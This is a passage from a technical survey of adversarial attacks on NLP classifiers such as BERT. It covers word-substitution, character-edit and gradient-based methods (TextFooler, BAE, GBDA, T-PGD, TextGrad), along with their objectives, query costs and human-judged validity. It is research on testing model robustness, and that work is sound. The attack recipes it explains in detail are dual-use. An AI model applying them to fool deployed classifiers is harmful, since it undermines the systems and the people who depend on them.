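*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. It can also insert a mask next to a word, which adds a new word without removing any. Against a BERT classifier on short film reviews, replacement alone reduced accuracy to 44%, while TextFooler reduced it to 31%. Allowing either replacement or insertion at each position reduced accuracy to 20%.

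A word can fit the context and still have the wrong meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well suggest "bad". They rely on the sentence encoder to catch such cases. Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attack sentiment classifiers, but admit that some antonyms and unrelated words still get through.

### A shared library

Each of these attacks originally came with its own code, models and test samples, which made comparisons hard to trust. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks in one open-source library. They split every attack into a goal (such as causing any wrong label), a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method. TextFooler, for example, combines synonym swaps with three constraints and a greedy search. Researchers can change one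 of these parts and keep the rest.

Of the 16 attacks, half use a greedy search over ranked words, and only HotFlip has a transformation that uses gradients. Query attacks suit such a library because they work on any model that accepts text and returns scores. The library came with 82 trained models and let users run a published attack with a single command. Garg and Ramakrishnan added BAE to it, and later critics of these attacks used the library for their tests.

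Comparing the attacks side by side also showed how much a model's measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. One small sentiment classifier had 77.3% accuracy on unaltered film reviews. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip's word swaps, 25.5% under BAE and 2.2% under TextFooler. The attacks differ in both how they search and which edits they allow, so these figures don't show which search method is best.

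### What queries make easy and what they make hard

Query attacks work on models behind a paid interface and on models with steps that have no derivative. Filters are also easy to add, because a query attack can just discard candidates that fail a grammar checker, a dictionary lookup or a perplexity limit, whereas a gradient method has to build each constraint into its optimisation.

The main drawbacks are the number of queries and the uncertainty about what the search has missed. TextFooler needs roughly two to eight queries per word of text. It used 166 queries for short film reviews and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885 words. PGD with 20 steps needs 20 forward and backward passes for an image of any size.

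More queries can also find more adversarial examples. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited texts and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. With TextFooler's own constraints applied to both searches, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews, using 3,226 queries per review on average, and the greedy search succeeded on 91.1%, using 77. TextFooler had seemed the stronger attack in earlier results because its constraints were looser.

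The greedy search therefore missed some examples, and no one knows how many the genetic algorithm missed. PGD restarts ended at similar losses, but none of these papers reports comparable evidence for word substitution.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem in training, where the attack has to run on thousands of texts and run again as the model changes. Jin and colleagues generated one set of adversarial examples and added it to the training data, which raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same with five random seeds and found no significant gain. Because results varied widely between seeds, they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model and been lucky.

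Training on random word swaps takes less computation and may improve robustness more. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used gradients to pick important words in each training text and replaced them with random words from a synonym list like TextFooler's, without searching for the most harmful replacements. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered text.

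### When a success is not an error

Chen and colleagues give an example in which an attack changed the correct answer as well as the classifier's answer. BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate" in a positive review that began "I love the way that it took chances". The classifier then answered "negative", which is correct for the altered review but still counts as a successful attack.

Such cases distort the measured robustness. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 reviews and an attack changes its answer on 810 of those 900. The reported robust accuracy is 9%. If the correct label also changed in half of the 810, the attack has found only 405 real errors, which shows only that robust accuracy is at most 49.5%. The model may or may not be robust on the other 405 reviews, because the search stopped at a spurious success. A weak attack on images can only make a model look too robust, but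 loose constraints in a text attack can also make it look too fragile.

People have to judge how often this happens, and their answers depend heavily on what they are asked. Jin and colleagues asked two people to label 100 altered sentences from each of two datasets. The labels matched those of the original sentences 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for natural language inference. The judges also rated the altered sentences as very similar to the originals, averaging 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 respectively.

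Morris and colleagues considered "similar" too vague, since two long passages that differ in three words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. They showed people both versions side by side with the differences highlighted and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (agree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of the original genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4. A grammar checker found more errors after the edits than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples.

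They then tightened TextFooler's constraints, without changing its search method, until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word to 0.9, from what they report as 0.5 (Jin and colleagues report 0.7), required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error.

| Dataset | Success rate with original constraints | Success rate with tightened constraints |
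|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in success rate came from the word-similarity threshold. Removing it brought the rate on Yelp back up to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by only half a percentage point. The strict rules probably excluded some good swaps too, since Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted a number of swaps below these thresholds.

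Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion by asking about single swaps. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed people 100 swaps with a few words of context and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity of the four, so a high score from the sentence encoder does not reliably show that a swap preserves meaning.

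Hauser and colleagues counted an attacked text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If 24% of swaps are valid, a text with two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid, and a text with three has about a 1% chance. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack made gave an estimate that 96% to 99% of the examples were invalid. The calculation assumes that swaps in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too low, since people are less likely to accept a sentence as the changes add up. But the estimate could also be too high, because good swaps may be concentrated in texts whose words have close synonyms.

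Their standard is also stricter than measuring robustness requires. Replacing "riveting" with "enjoyable" changes the meaning of a review but not its sentiment, so a classifier that then labels the review negative has made a real error. Studies that asked people to label the texts found fewer spurious cases. When Li and colleagues did this, people's accuracy fell from 91% on the original texts to 85% on the altered ones for IMDB, and from 90% to 70% for MNLI.

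In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected labels on a larger scale. They ran a range of published attacks on five language tasks, then kept an example only if at least four of five trained annotators gave it the original label. They state in the abstract that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. But this figure includes the 60% to 80% of examples that automatic filters removed before anyone read them. The filters removed examples that changed more than 15% of the words, and also examples that failed to fool two other models, which can happen even when an example is valid.

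Of the examples that people read, about 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% failed because they agreed on a different label. These shares may overstate how often the attacks fail in general. If an edit changes the correct answer, all three models are likely to change their answers too, so the automatic filter would tend to keep such examples.

Chen and colleagues' annotators judged valid only 25.5% of the examples from a BERT-based attack, 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from an attack that adds typing errors. TextGrad, which does use gradients, has a similar problem. Hou and colleagues report that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning. The estimates vary too much to be used to correct a published success rate, but even the most favorable ones imply that a noticeable share of successes are spurious.

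People can also often tell when TextFooler has altered a text. Morris and colleagues mixed original film reviews with TextFooler's versions and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People judged 81% of the originals to be real, but only 43% of the altered reviews. With the tightened constraints, their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's survey, BAE's replacements, which BERT suggests, read more naturally than TextFooler's. On one dataset, they scored 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler and 4.26 for the originals.

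Software can also spot most of these texts. Wang, Bao and colleagues trained a detector to recognise altered text. When they required attacks to keep the detector's score below a set threshold, the success rates of existing attacks dropped sharply.

### Fewer queries and faster training

Recent work still chooses the position first but does so more efficiently. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attack classifiers that return only a label. TextFooler's ranking hardly works on these classifiers because deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged. Liang and colleagues also object to scoring words one at a time, since a prediction may depend on several words together.

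PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that holds the prediction in place. For a candidate group $S$, it keeps those words, randomly alters the others and measures how often the label stays the same:

$$p_S = P\left(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ keeps every word in } S\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a random variant and $f$ is the classifier. The attack starts with single words and adds one at a time until $p_S$ passes a threshold. In the fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" scored highest of the single words but stayed below the threshold, and adding "character" raised $p_S$ above it. To save queries, the attack concentrates them on groups whose scores are too close to tell apart. It then replaces the words in the chosen group with synonyms.

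Liang and colleagues report that their attack, limited to 100 queries per text, balances high success and few changed words better than seven earlier label-only attacks, including on large language models. But its replacements come from the same adjusted word vectors that TextFooler uses, so the doubts about meaning still apply. The attack also stops immediately on texts whose label rarely changes when it masks random words. This saves queries, but an evaluator would count those texts as robust after hardly any search.

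Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made position-first search fast enough for training. They worked on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space, and wanted its text network to give nearly the same vector after a small edit to the caption. They cite Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) as evidence that word swaps often change the meaning, so they edited single characters instead and barred edits that produce a new English word.

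Their attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the vector furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. It tests 100 variants whatever the length of the text, so it can process a whole batch of captions in two rounds. Attacking a batch of 128 took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a more thorough character attack. After one pass through the training data, the two resulting models had almost the same accuracy on AG's News when Charmer attacked them, at 59.8% and 60.2%.

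In a longer training run, the method raised a larger CLIP model's accuracy under one-character changes from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random character changes, with no search, gave about half that gain.

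## GBDA: optimising a probability distribution over sentences

HotFlip and the query attacks change whole tokens at once, so neither can take small steps as PGD does. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to take small steps on text, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). GBDA makes small changes to the probabilities with which a random process picks each token, and draws real sentences from that process only at the end.

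Other researchers had similar ideas at about the same time. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a learned attack for the same purpose. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) adjusts a language model until the texts it produces fool the classifier. GBDA has no generator to train and optimises a new distribution for each text.

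### A weight for every token at every position

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, GBDA keeps a table $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns. A softmax turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating its numbers and dividing each exponential by their total. Drawing one token from each row gives a sentence.

Every entry starts at 0 except the one for the original token in each row, which starts at 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens, a value of 15 gives the original token a probability of about 99%, and 12 gives it about 84%. In a 50-token text, a random draw would therefore change an average of about half a token at 15 and about eight tokens at 12.

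The attack then adjusts the whole table by gradient descent, choosing which words to change and what to replace them with in the same optimisation. If changing "slow" helps more than changing "plot", the gradient shifts probability away from "slow" and towards the replacements that work there. But the attack draws from each row independently, so the table can't represent "change both words or neither". If two replacements work only together and each has a probability of one half, only a quarter of the draws contain both.

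### Random draws that have a gradient

Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so it has no useful derivative. GBDA avoids this problem with a method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016). The method builds on an older way of drawing from a list of probabilities, which adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the entry with the largest total. This selects each entry with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is in the added numbers, and the only step without a usable derivative is picking the largest total.

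Jang and colleagues replaced that step with a softmax. For one position, with table entries $\Theta_j$ and random numbers $g_j$, the result is

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_j + g_j)/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_v + g_v)/T\right)}$$

The output is a blend of tokens whose weights add up to 1, and the temperature $T$ sets how even the blend is. Suppose only two tokens matter and their totals are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.1, the first token gets more than 0.9999, so the blend is almost a single token. At 10, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48.

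A low temperature therefore keeps the blends close to real text, but Jang and colleagues found that it also makes the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next, so they started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. GBDA seems to have kept the temperature fixed at 1, since its published code, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, never sets a temperature and 1 is the default in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax*.

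To run the classifier on a blend, GBDA averages the tokens' embeddings using the blend's weights. In the earlier example, "good" was at (1.0, 0.2) and "dull" at (−0.8, 0.1), so a blend of 0.7 "good" and 0.3 "dull" has the embedding (0.46, 0.17). The rest of the network works as usual, and the gradient flows back through the average and the softmax to every entry in the table.

Each of the 100 steps uses ten random blends of the text. The optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient so that an entry typically moves by up to about 0.3 per step, even when the gradient is tiny. If the original token's entry falls and another token's rises at that rate, a lead of 15 disappears in about 25 steps.

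### Three terms in one objective

GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\tilde\pi, y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\rho(x, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $y$ its correct label, and $\tilde\pi$ a random blend. The two $\lambda$s weight the second and third terms, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random numbers.

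The first term, $\ell$, is a margin loss. It is the classifier's score for the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, plus a margin $\kappa$, with any negative result replaced by 0. With scores of 4 and 1 and a margin of 5, the loss is 8. It reaches 0 only when a wrong label scores at least 5 higher than the correct one, and the attack then only has to reduce the other two terms.

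The second term uses a causal language model to favour fluent text. For real text, it is the negative log-likelihood, the sum of $-\log p$ over the tokens. The code divides this sum by the number of tokens, which gives the logarithm of the perplexity. For a blend, the term weights each candidate's $-\log p$ by its share. Suppose the language model gives "good" a probability of 1/4 and "dull" 1/16. In base 2, their $-\log p$ values are 2 and 4, so a blend of 0.7 "good" and 0.3 "dull" has a value of 2.6, and moving weight towards "good" lowers it. The language model also takes blends as context, so a token's value depends on the changes made before it.

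The third term is one minus the BERTScore, which measures how well the new text covers the meaning of the old. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. For each token in the original, BERTScore finds the most similar vector in the new text. It then averages these similarities, counting rare words more heavily. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues gave this term a weight between 20 and 200 and the fluency term a weight of 1.

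GBDA is the first attack in the series with a gradient for the fluency of the whole text. But its constraints on fluency and meaning are only penalties, whereas PGD's projection enforces its limit exactly. If an edit lowers the margin loss enough, that outweighs the penalty for a less natural sentence or a larger change in meaning. GBDA also doesn't limit how many words change.

### When a blend succeeds and its words fail

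As with any continuous relaxation, a blend of tokens can achieve a low loss even when none of the individual tokens does. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the attacker wants to minimise a loss equal to the square of the embedding. An even blend has an embedding of 0 and a loss of 0, but each real token has a loss of 1.

The random numbers reduce this problem but do not remove it. With equal table entries and a temperature of 1, the weight on the first token is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average loss is then 1/3, still far below the loss of 1 that either token gives. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the average to about 0.90.

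After the optimisation, GBDA draws real sentences from the table and runs the classifier on each, stopping at the first one the classifier gets wrong or after 100, so the optimisation doesn't have to make most of the sentences adversarial. If only 5% of them fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 99.4%, and at 1% it is still 63%. Sampling would not help in the two-token example.

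The fluency and similarity terms have the same gap because they are also computed on blends. Sampling doesn't correct the gap for these terms, since the attack checks only whether the classifier gets the samples wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that one could also filter the samples for naturalness at this stage, but they did not do so.

The gap can be large for an attack that never has to stay near real tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimises a free embedding to keep a model generating until it reaches its length limit. Projecting the embedding to the nearest real tokens typically returned the loss to its level before optimisation. GBDA's blends are more constrained than a free embedding, but GBDA has also mostly failed on large language models.

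### How far the gradient holds along a blend

As with HotFlip's swaps, the gradient predicts the effect of changing a blend accurately only when the change is small. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, measured this on 190 sentences of financial news. They turned each sentence into blended tokens and calculated which change to the blend should move FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, towards another label fastest. They measured the size of a change by how far it moved the sentence's vector in Sentence-BERT, a second model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

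On average, FinBERT's score changed as the gradient predicted up to a distance of about 0.03. Beyond that, it changed less than predicted. The predicted change grows without limit, but a blend is an average of token embeddings, so it stays within the region between them. None of the real paraphrases that the researchers generated was closer to its original than about 0.25, roughly eight times the distance at which the prediction stopped being accurate.

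The 0.03 figure comes from favourable conditions, with only about 42% of the weight on each original token. When nearly all the weight was on the original token, the prediction failed much sooner. In the paper's analysis, the error over a small distance $\eta$ is of order $\eta^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures the second model's sensitivity in its least sensitive direction. Near real text, the softmax is so flat that $\beta$ is almost zero, which makes the bound on the error very large.

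This is a more serious problem for methods like HotFlip, which predict the effect of a whole edit from one gradient, than for GBDA, which recomputes the gradient 100 times. But it suggests that GBDA needs those repeated steps, and that the first steps, when the table is closest to real text, are the least reliable.

### Results in 2021

The April 2021 preprint by Guo and colleagues reports that GBDA cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. The version published that November gives 3.5%. Across three models and five datasets, accuracy under attack was below 10% in almost every case. The main exceptions were attacks on the first of the two sentences in natural language inference, where accuracy was mostly between 10% and 14%.

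BERT-Attack had cut the same AG News classifier's accuracy to 10.6%, but without using the classifier's weights. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues optimised the probability table on a different model, GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 sentences from it and tried them on BERT. This method needs only BERT's labels, while the other attacks need its output probabilities. The table below shows the AG News results, with similarity scored by the Universal Sentence Encoder.

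| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

The query counts exclude the optimisation on GPT-2. Guo and colleagues also attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with a table optimised on a GPT-2 classifier of IMDB reviews, so both the model and its training data differed. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 26.1%.

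A GBDA attack took about 20 seconds per example, similar to BERT-Attack. Each attack processes 1,000 blended texts (ten in each of 100 steps), and each text requires a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the language model. PGD typically needs 20 pairs of forward and backward passes through one model.

Working on tokens also introduces a small error. An attack might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy". When the word is passed to the classifier as ordinary text, the tokeniser splits it into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens from the ones the attack optimised. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. They calculated all their accuracy figures after tokenising the text again, so the error doesn't inflate them.

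### What the fluency term does, and what it misses

Guo and colleagues show the effect of the fluency term on a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union. Without the term, the attack changed "accession talks" to "accessrage negotiations". With it, the attack changed "accession talks with Turkey" to "accession talks with Barcelona". Both versions fooled the classifier. The second is grammatical and uses real words, but it is absurd as news because the term rewards likely wording, not sense.

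The GBDA paper gives no perplexity figures with and without the fluency term. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide some outside evidence in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, which compares GBDA with five other attacks. Against BERT on AG News, GBDA raised perplexity by 86 and the others by 394 to 625. The comparison probably favours GBDA somewhat, because they measured perplexity with GPT-2 and GBDA's fluency term comes from the same type of model.

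A fluent edit can still change the correct answer. In one published example from natural language inference, the first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official limits "where available". The second originally read "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", and the classifier correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier then predicted that the first sentence implied the second.

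Guo and colleagues cite this swap as a sign that the attack tends to preserve parts of speech. But the new sentence says, in poor English, that there are assigned values and that they vary. It no longer contradicts the first sentence and arguably follows from it. The classifier was right to change its answer, so this is probably not an adversarial example. Another of the three inference examples in the published version turns "There isn't a fair representation" into "There isn also a fair representation", which also loses the negation. The similarity term did not prevent either change, presumably because most of the words, and so most of the vectors, stayed nearly the same.

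In the paper's human evaluation, workers saw one original and one altered Yelp review and had ten seconds to say which was altered. They were right 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages cover a little over 3,000 judgements, and if these were split evenly between the two attacks, the two-point difference could easily be chance. The workers weren't asked whether the altered reviews still had the same sentiment.

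### Fixed length, large tables and a shared vocabulary

Because the table has one row per original token, GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results less natural, since a good replacement sometimes needs one word more or fewer.

They also call the table "highly over-parameterized". For a 200-token review and BERT's vocabulary, it holds about 6.1 million numbers, though most adversarial examples need only a few changes. TextGrad later added separate weights for positions so that an attack could limit how many positions it edits.

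The fluency model causes a more practical difficulty, because it must share the classifier's vocabulary. The same row of weights blends embeddings in both models, so column 4,000 must stand for the same token in each. BERT and GPT-2 split text differently, so Guo and colleagues had to train a new language model on BERT's vocabulary to attack BERT. An evaluator therefore can't simply use the best language model available. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari could feed one set of blends to two models only because both happened to use the same vocabulary.

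GBDA also has more settings than PGD, and they don't carry over well. Guo and colleagues chose the similarity weight and the margin using held-out data. *SPARTA* (2025) adapts GBDA to models that mark the part of an image a written request refers to. Finding good settings took about 31 hours on 24 A100 graphics processors, and the best learning rate was 0.05, a sixth of GBDA's original value.

GBDA has become a common baseline for new attacks, but people who test defences often still use query attacks. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, proposes a defence against word substitution and measures accuracy under a genetic attack and two other word-substitution attacks from 2019 and 2020.

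### Decoding embeddings back into text

Instead of blending tokens, Yuan and colleagues apply PGD to the embeddings and let a masked language model turn the result back into words. Their attack, T-PGD, uses the attacker's own copy of BERT, trained on the same kind of task as the victim. It works as follows:

1. It masks one random word in the text, computes the embeddings and adds a little random noise to them.
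2. It runs the altered embeddings through the first several layers of BERT. BERT's output layer for filling gaps then reads off the most likely token at each position.
3. If this gives a new text that is more similar to the original than any earlier candidate, the attack tries it on the victim and looks only at the label. It stops if the label is wrong, the similarity is above a threshold and no word has become its antonym.
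4. Otherwise, it computes the gradient of its own BERT's loss, takes a small step and keeps the total change to the embeddings within a fixed radius.

The next round continues from the altered embeddings, not the decoded words, so steps too small to change any word can add up. This keeps the attack from snapping back to "good" after every step. Decoding through several layers also lets the surrounding words influence each choice, unlike projection onto the nearest token.

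A gap between relaxed and real text remains because the gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings, not the decoded sentence. But T-PGD checks real text throughout the search, while GBDA checks it only at the end. The radius limits how far the embeddings can move, but not how many words can change.

T-PGD adds a term that rewards reconstructing the original text, to keep the decoder accurate. Removing this term raised the success rate against BERT on short film reviews from 97.0% to 100%, but average similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity rose from 344 to 876. Replacing the gradient steps with random noise of the same average size gave a success rate of 47.5%, so the gradient accounts for about half of the successes.

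On the same kind of reviews, T-PGD changed fewer words than the other attacks. These are the results against XLNet, another pretrained model:

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 56.56% | 0.64 | 44.98% | 103 |
| TextFooler | 89.17% | 0.82 | 20.16% | 97 |
| BERT-Attack | 97.26% | 0.84 | 23.83% | 67 |
| T-PGD | 97.29% | 0.91 | 14.84% | 211 |

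GBDA did much worse here than in its original evaluation. On AG News, Yuan and colleagues report a success rate of 77.66% against BERT, whereas the accuracy figures in the original transfer test imply about 91%. Yuan and colleagues may have allowed GBDA fewer samples. If the average of 103 queries includes the 43% of attacks that failed, each failure used at most about 240 queries, far fewer than the 1,000 in the original test. But changing 45% of the words in a short review is a weakness, and it fits with an attack that limits its changes only through a penalty.

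Yuan and colleagues also asked three people to label reviews without knowing their source. The labellers were 92% accurate on original reviews, 68% on T-PGD's and 48% on BERT-Attack's, which is no better than guessing between two labels. T-PGD kept the sentiment more often than BERT-Attack, but people no longer gave the original label for roughly a quarter of its reviews, so its 97% success rate overstates how many real errors it found.

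## TextGrad: choosing the position and the word together

GBDA can change any number of words. An attack with a strict budget can edit only a few positions, so it has to pick them well. But how useful a position is depends on which word the attack puts there.

Suppose that a classifier's score for the correct label of a review is 0.40 above its next-highest score. It makes an error once this margin drops below zero. The attacker may change one word out of two:

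| | Fall in margin if the attacker deletes the word | Fall in margin with the best replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Word 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

TextFooler ranks positions by the effect of deletion, so it would edit word 1. The best replacement there leaves a margin of 0.10, and the classifier still gives the correct answer. Replacing word 2 would have lowered the margin to −0.05 and caused an error.

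Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* how much this weakens an attack in practice. Their query attack, Charmer, first puts a space at each position to see how much the loss changes, then tries every character at the most promising positions. When it kept 20 positions, it fooled a BERT classifier on 97.0% of inputs from RTE, a small natural language inference dataset. When it kept only the top position, the rate was 89.6%. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, both versions always succeeded, but the one-position version needed an average of 1.74 character edits instead of 1.47.

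An attacker can avoid the problem by trying every candidate word at every position, which takes many queries, or by using HotFlip's estimate, which is often wrong. TextGrad, which Hou and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, adjusts the choice of positions and words together over many gradient steps.

### Two sets of variables

TextGrad gives each position $i$ a site variable $z_i$, which is 1 if the attack edits that position and 0 if it doesn't. Each candidate $j$ at that position has a replacement variable $u_{ij}$, which is 1 for the chosen candidate and 0 for the others. If $x_i$ is the embedding of the original token and $s_{ij}$ is the embedding of a candidate, the classifier receives

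$$x_i^{\mathrm{adv}} = (1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\,s_{ij}$$

The chosen candidate replaces the original token when $z_i$ is 1, and the original stays when $z_i$ is 0. The attack budget caps the sum of the site variables at $k$.

The candidates come from a masked language model that reads the unmasked sentence, as in BERT-Attack. TextGrad edits only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and leaves stop-words alone. It removes word fragments and antonyms listed in the WordNet dictionary from the candidates. With 50 candidates per position, a 20-token sentence has 20 site variables and at most 1,000 replacement variables. GBDA's table for the same sentence would have about 610,000 entries.

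To use gradients, TextGrad relaxes both sets of variables so that each variable can take any value between 0 and 1. The site weights can add up to at most $k$, and the replacement weights at each position must add up to 1. TextGrad treats these weights as probabilities.

### Gradients from real sentences

At every step, TextGrad draws 20 versions of the sentence made of real tokens, whereas GBDA runs the classifier on blends of tokens. In each version, TextGrad edits position $i$ with probability equal to its site weight and picks the new token at random according to the replacement weights. It then averages the gradient of the loss over the 20 versions.

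Sampling a token is not differentiable, so the backward pass needs a workaround. Hou and colleagues compare theirs to the straight-through estimator, which gives only an approximate gradient. But the classifier receives only real tokens, so the attack can't reach a low loss with a blend of tokens that matches no real sentence.

Differentiating the formula above shows what the gradient measures. If $\hat s_i$ is the embedding of the candidate drawn at position $i$, the slope for the site variable is

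$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (\hat s_i - x_i)^\top \nabla_{x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}} L$$

This is HotFlip's estimate for swapping the original token for the candidate, and HotFlip makes a whole swap based on one such estimate. TextGrad averages the estimate over 20 texts in which other words have changed too and uses the average only to shift some probabilities. It then draws new texts and computes the estimate again, so one bad estimate does less damage.

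The slope for a position depends on the candidates that TextGrad draws there, so the choice of word influences the choice of position. In the example, suppose each word has two candidates. Word 1's candidates lower the margin by 0.30 and 0.20, and word 2's lower it by 0.45 and 0.05. While the candidates are equally likely, the average fall is 0.25 at both positions, so neither looks better. Over the next steps, the replacement weights shift towards the better candidate for each word. Once that candidate has 90% of the weight, the average fall is 0.29 at word 1 and 0.41 at word 2, and the site weights shift towards word 2.

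This works only if the slopes are roughly right, and even then the attack can overlook an excellent candidate. In the formula, $z_i$ multiplies the replacement variables, so a draw that leaves a position unedited gives no information about which candidate would be best there. If a position's site weight falls to zero early on, its replacement weights stop changing. TextGrad can reduce this risk by restarting from different weights up to ten times.

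### A loss that switches off

Like GBDA, TextGrad uses a margin loss, but it doesn't require the wrong label to lead by a set amount:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{atk}} = \max\left\{Z_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0} Z_i,\; 0\right\}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$, and $t_0$ is the label it gave the original text. Once another label's score reaches that of $t_0$, the loss and its gradient are 0, and only the fluency term affects the search.

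Hou and colleagues chose this loss because cross-entropy keeps rewarding stronger edits after the classifier's prediction has already changed, and stronger edits tend to make the text less fluent.

The fluency term is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\left(\ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}(x_i)\right)$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}$ is the masked language model's loss for a token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that token at that position. Each possible edit thus has a price. An edit is expensive if the new word is much less likely than the original. The term adds up the prices of the edits that the attack makes.

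TextGrad can compute these penalties practically because it can use the masked language model that the classifier was built on. Hou and colleagues could therefore attack classifiers based on RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, whereas GBDA's published code supports only BERT.

But each edit's penalty assumes that the rest of the sentence stays the same. In a sentence that mentions "hot coffee", changing "hot" to "iced" gives "iced coffee", and changing "coffee" to "soup" gives "hot soup". Both are natural, so each edit gets a low penalty. Making both edits gives "iced soup", which is odd, but the fluency term only adds the two low penalties. The term can also penalize a natural phrase too heavily, as when "strong tea" becomes "powerful engine" through two edits that each sound wrong alone. GBDA's fluency term avoids this problem because it scores the altered text as a whole.

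When an attack can change a quarter of the words, its edits will often be close enough to affect each other. TextGrad partly accounts for these effects at the end of the search, when it measures the perplexity of whole texts.

### Projecting onto a budget

After each step, the site weights may add up to more than the budget, so TextGrad projects them back, as PGD does with pixels. Clipping each weight to the range from 0 to 1 isn't enough, because the budget limits their sum. The projection finds the allowed set of weights closest to the current one:

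$$\Pi(\tilde z)_i = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; \tilde z_i - \mu\right)\right)$$
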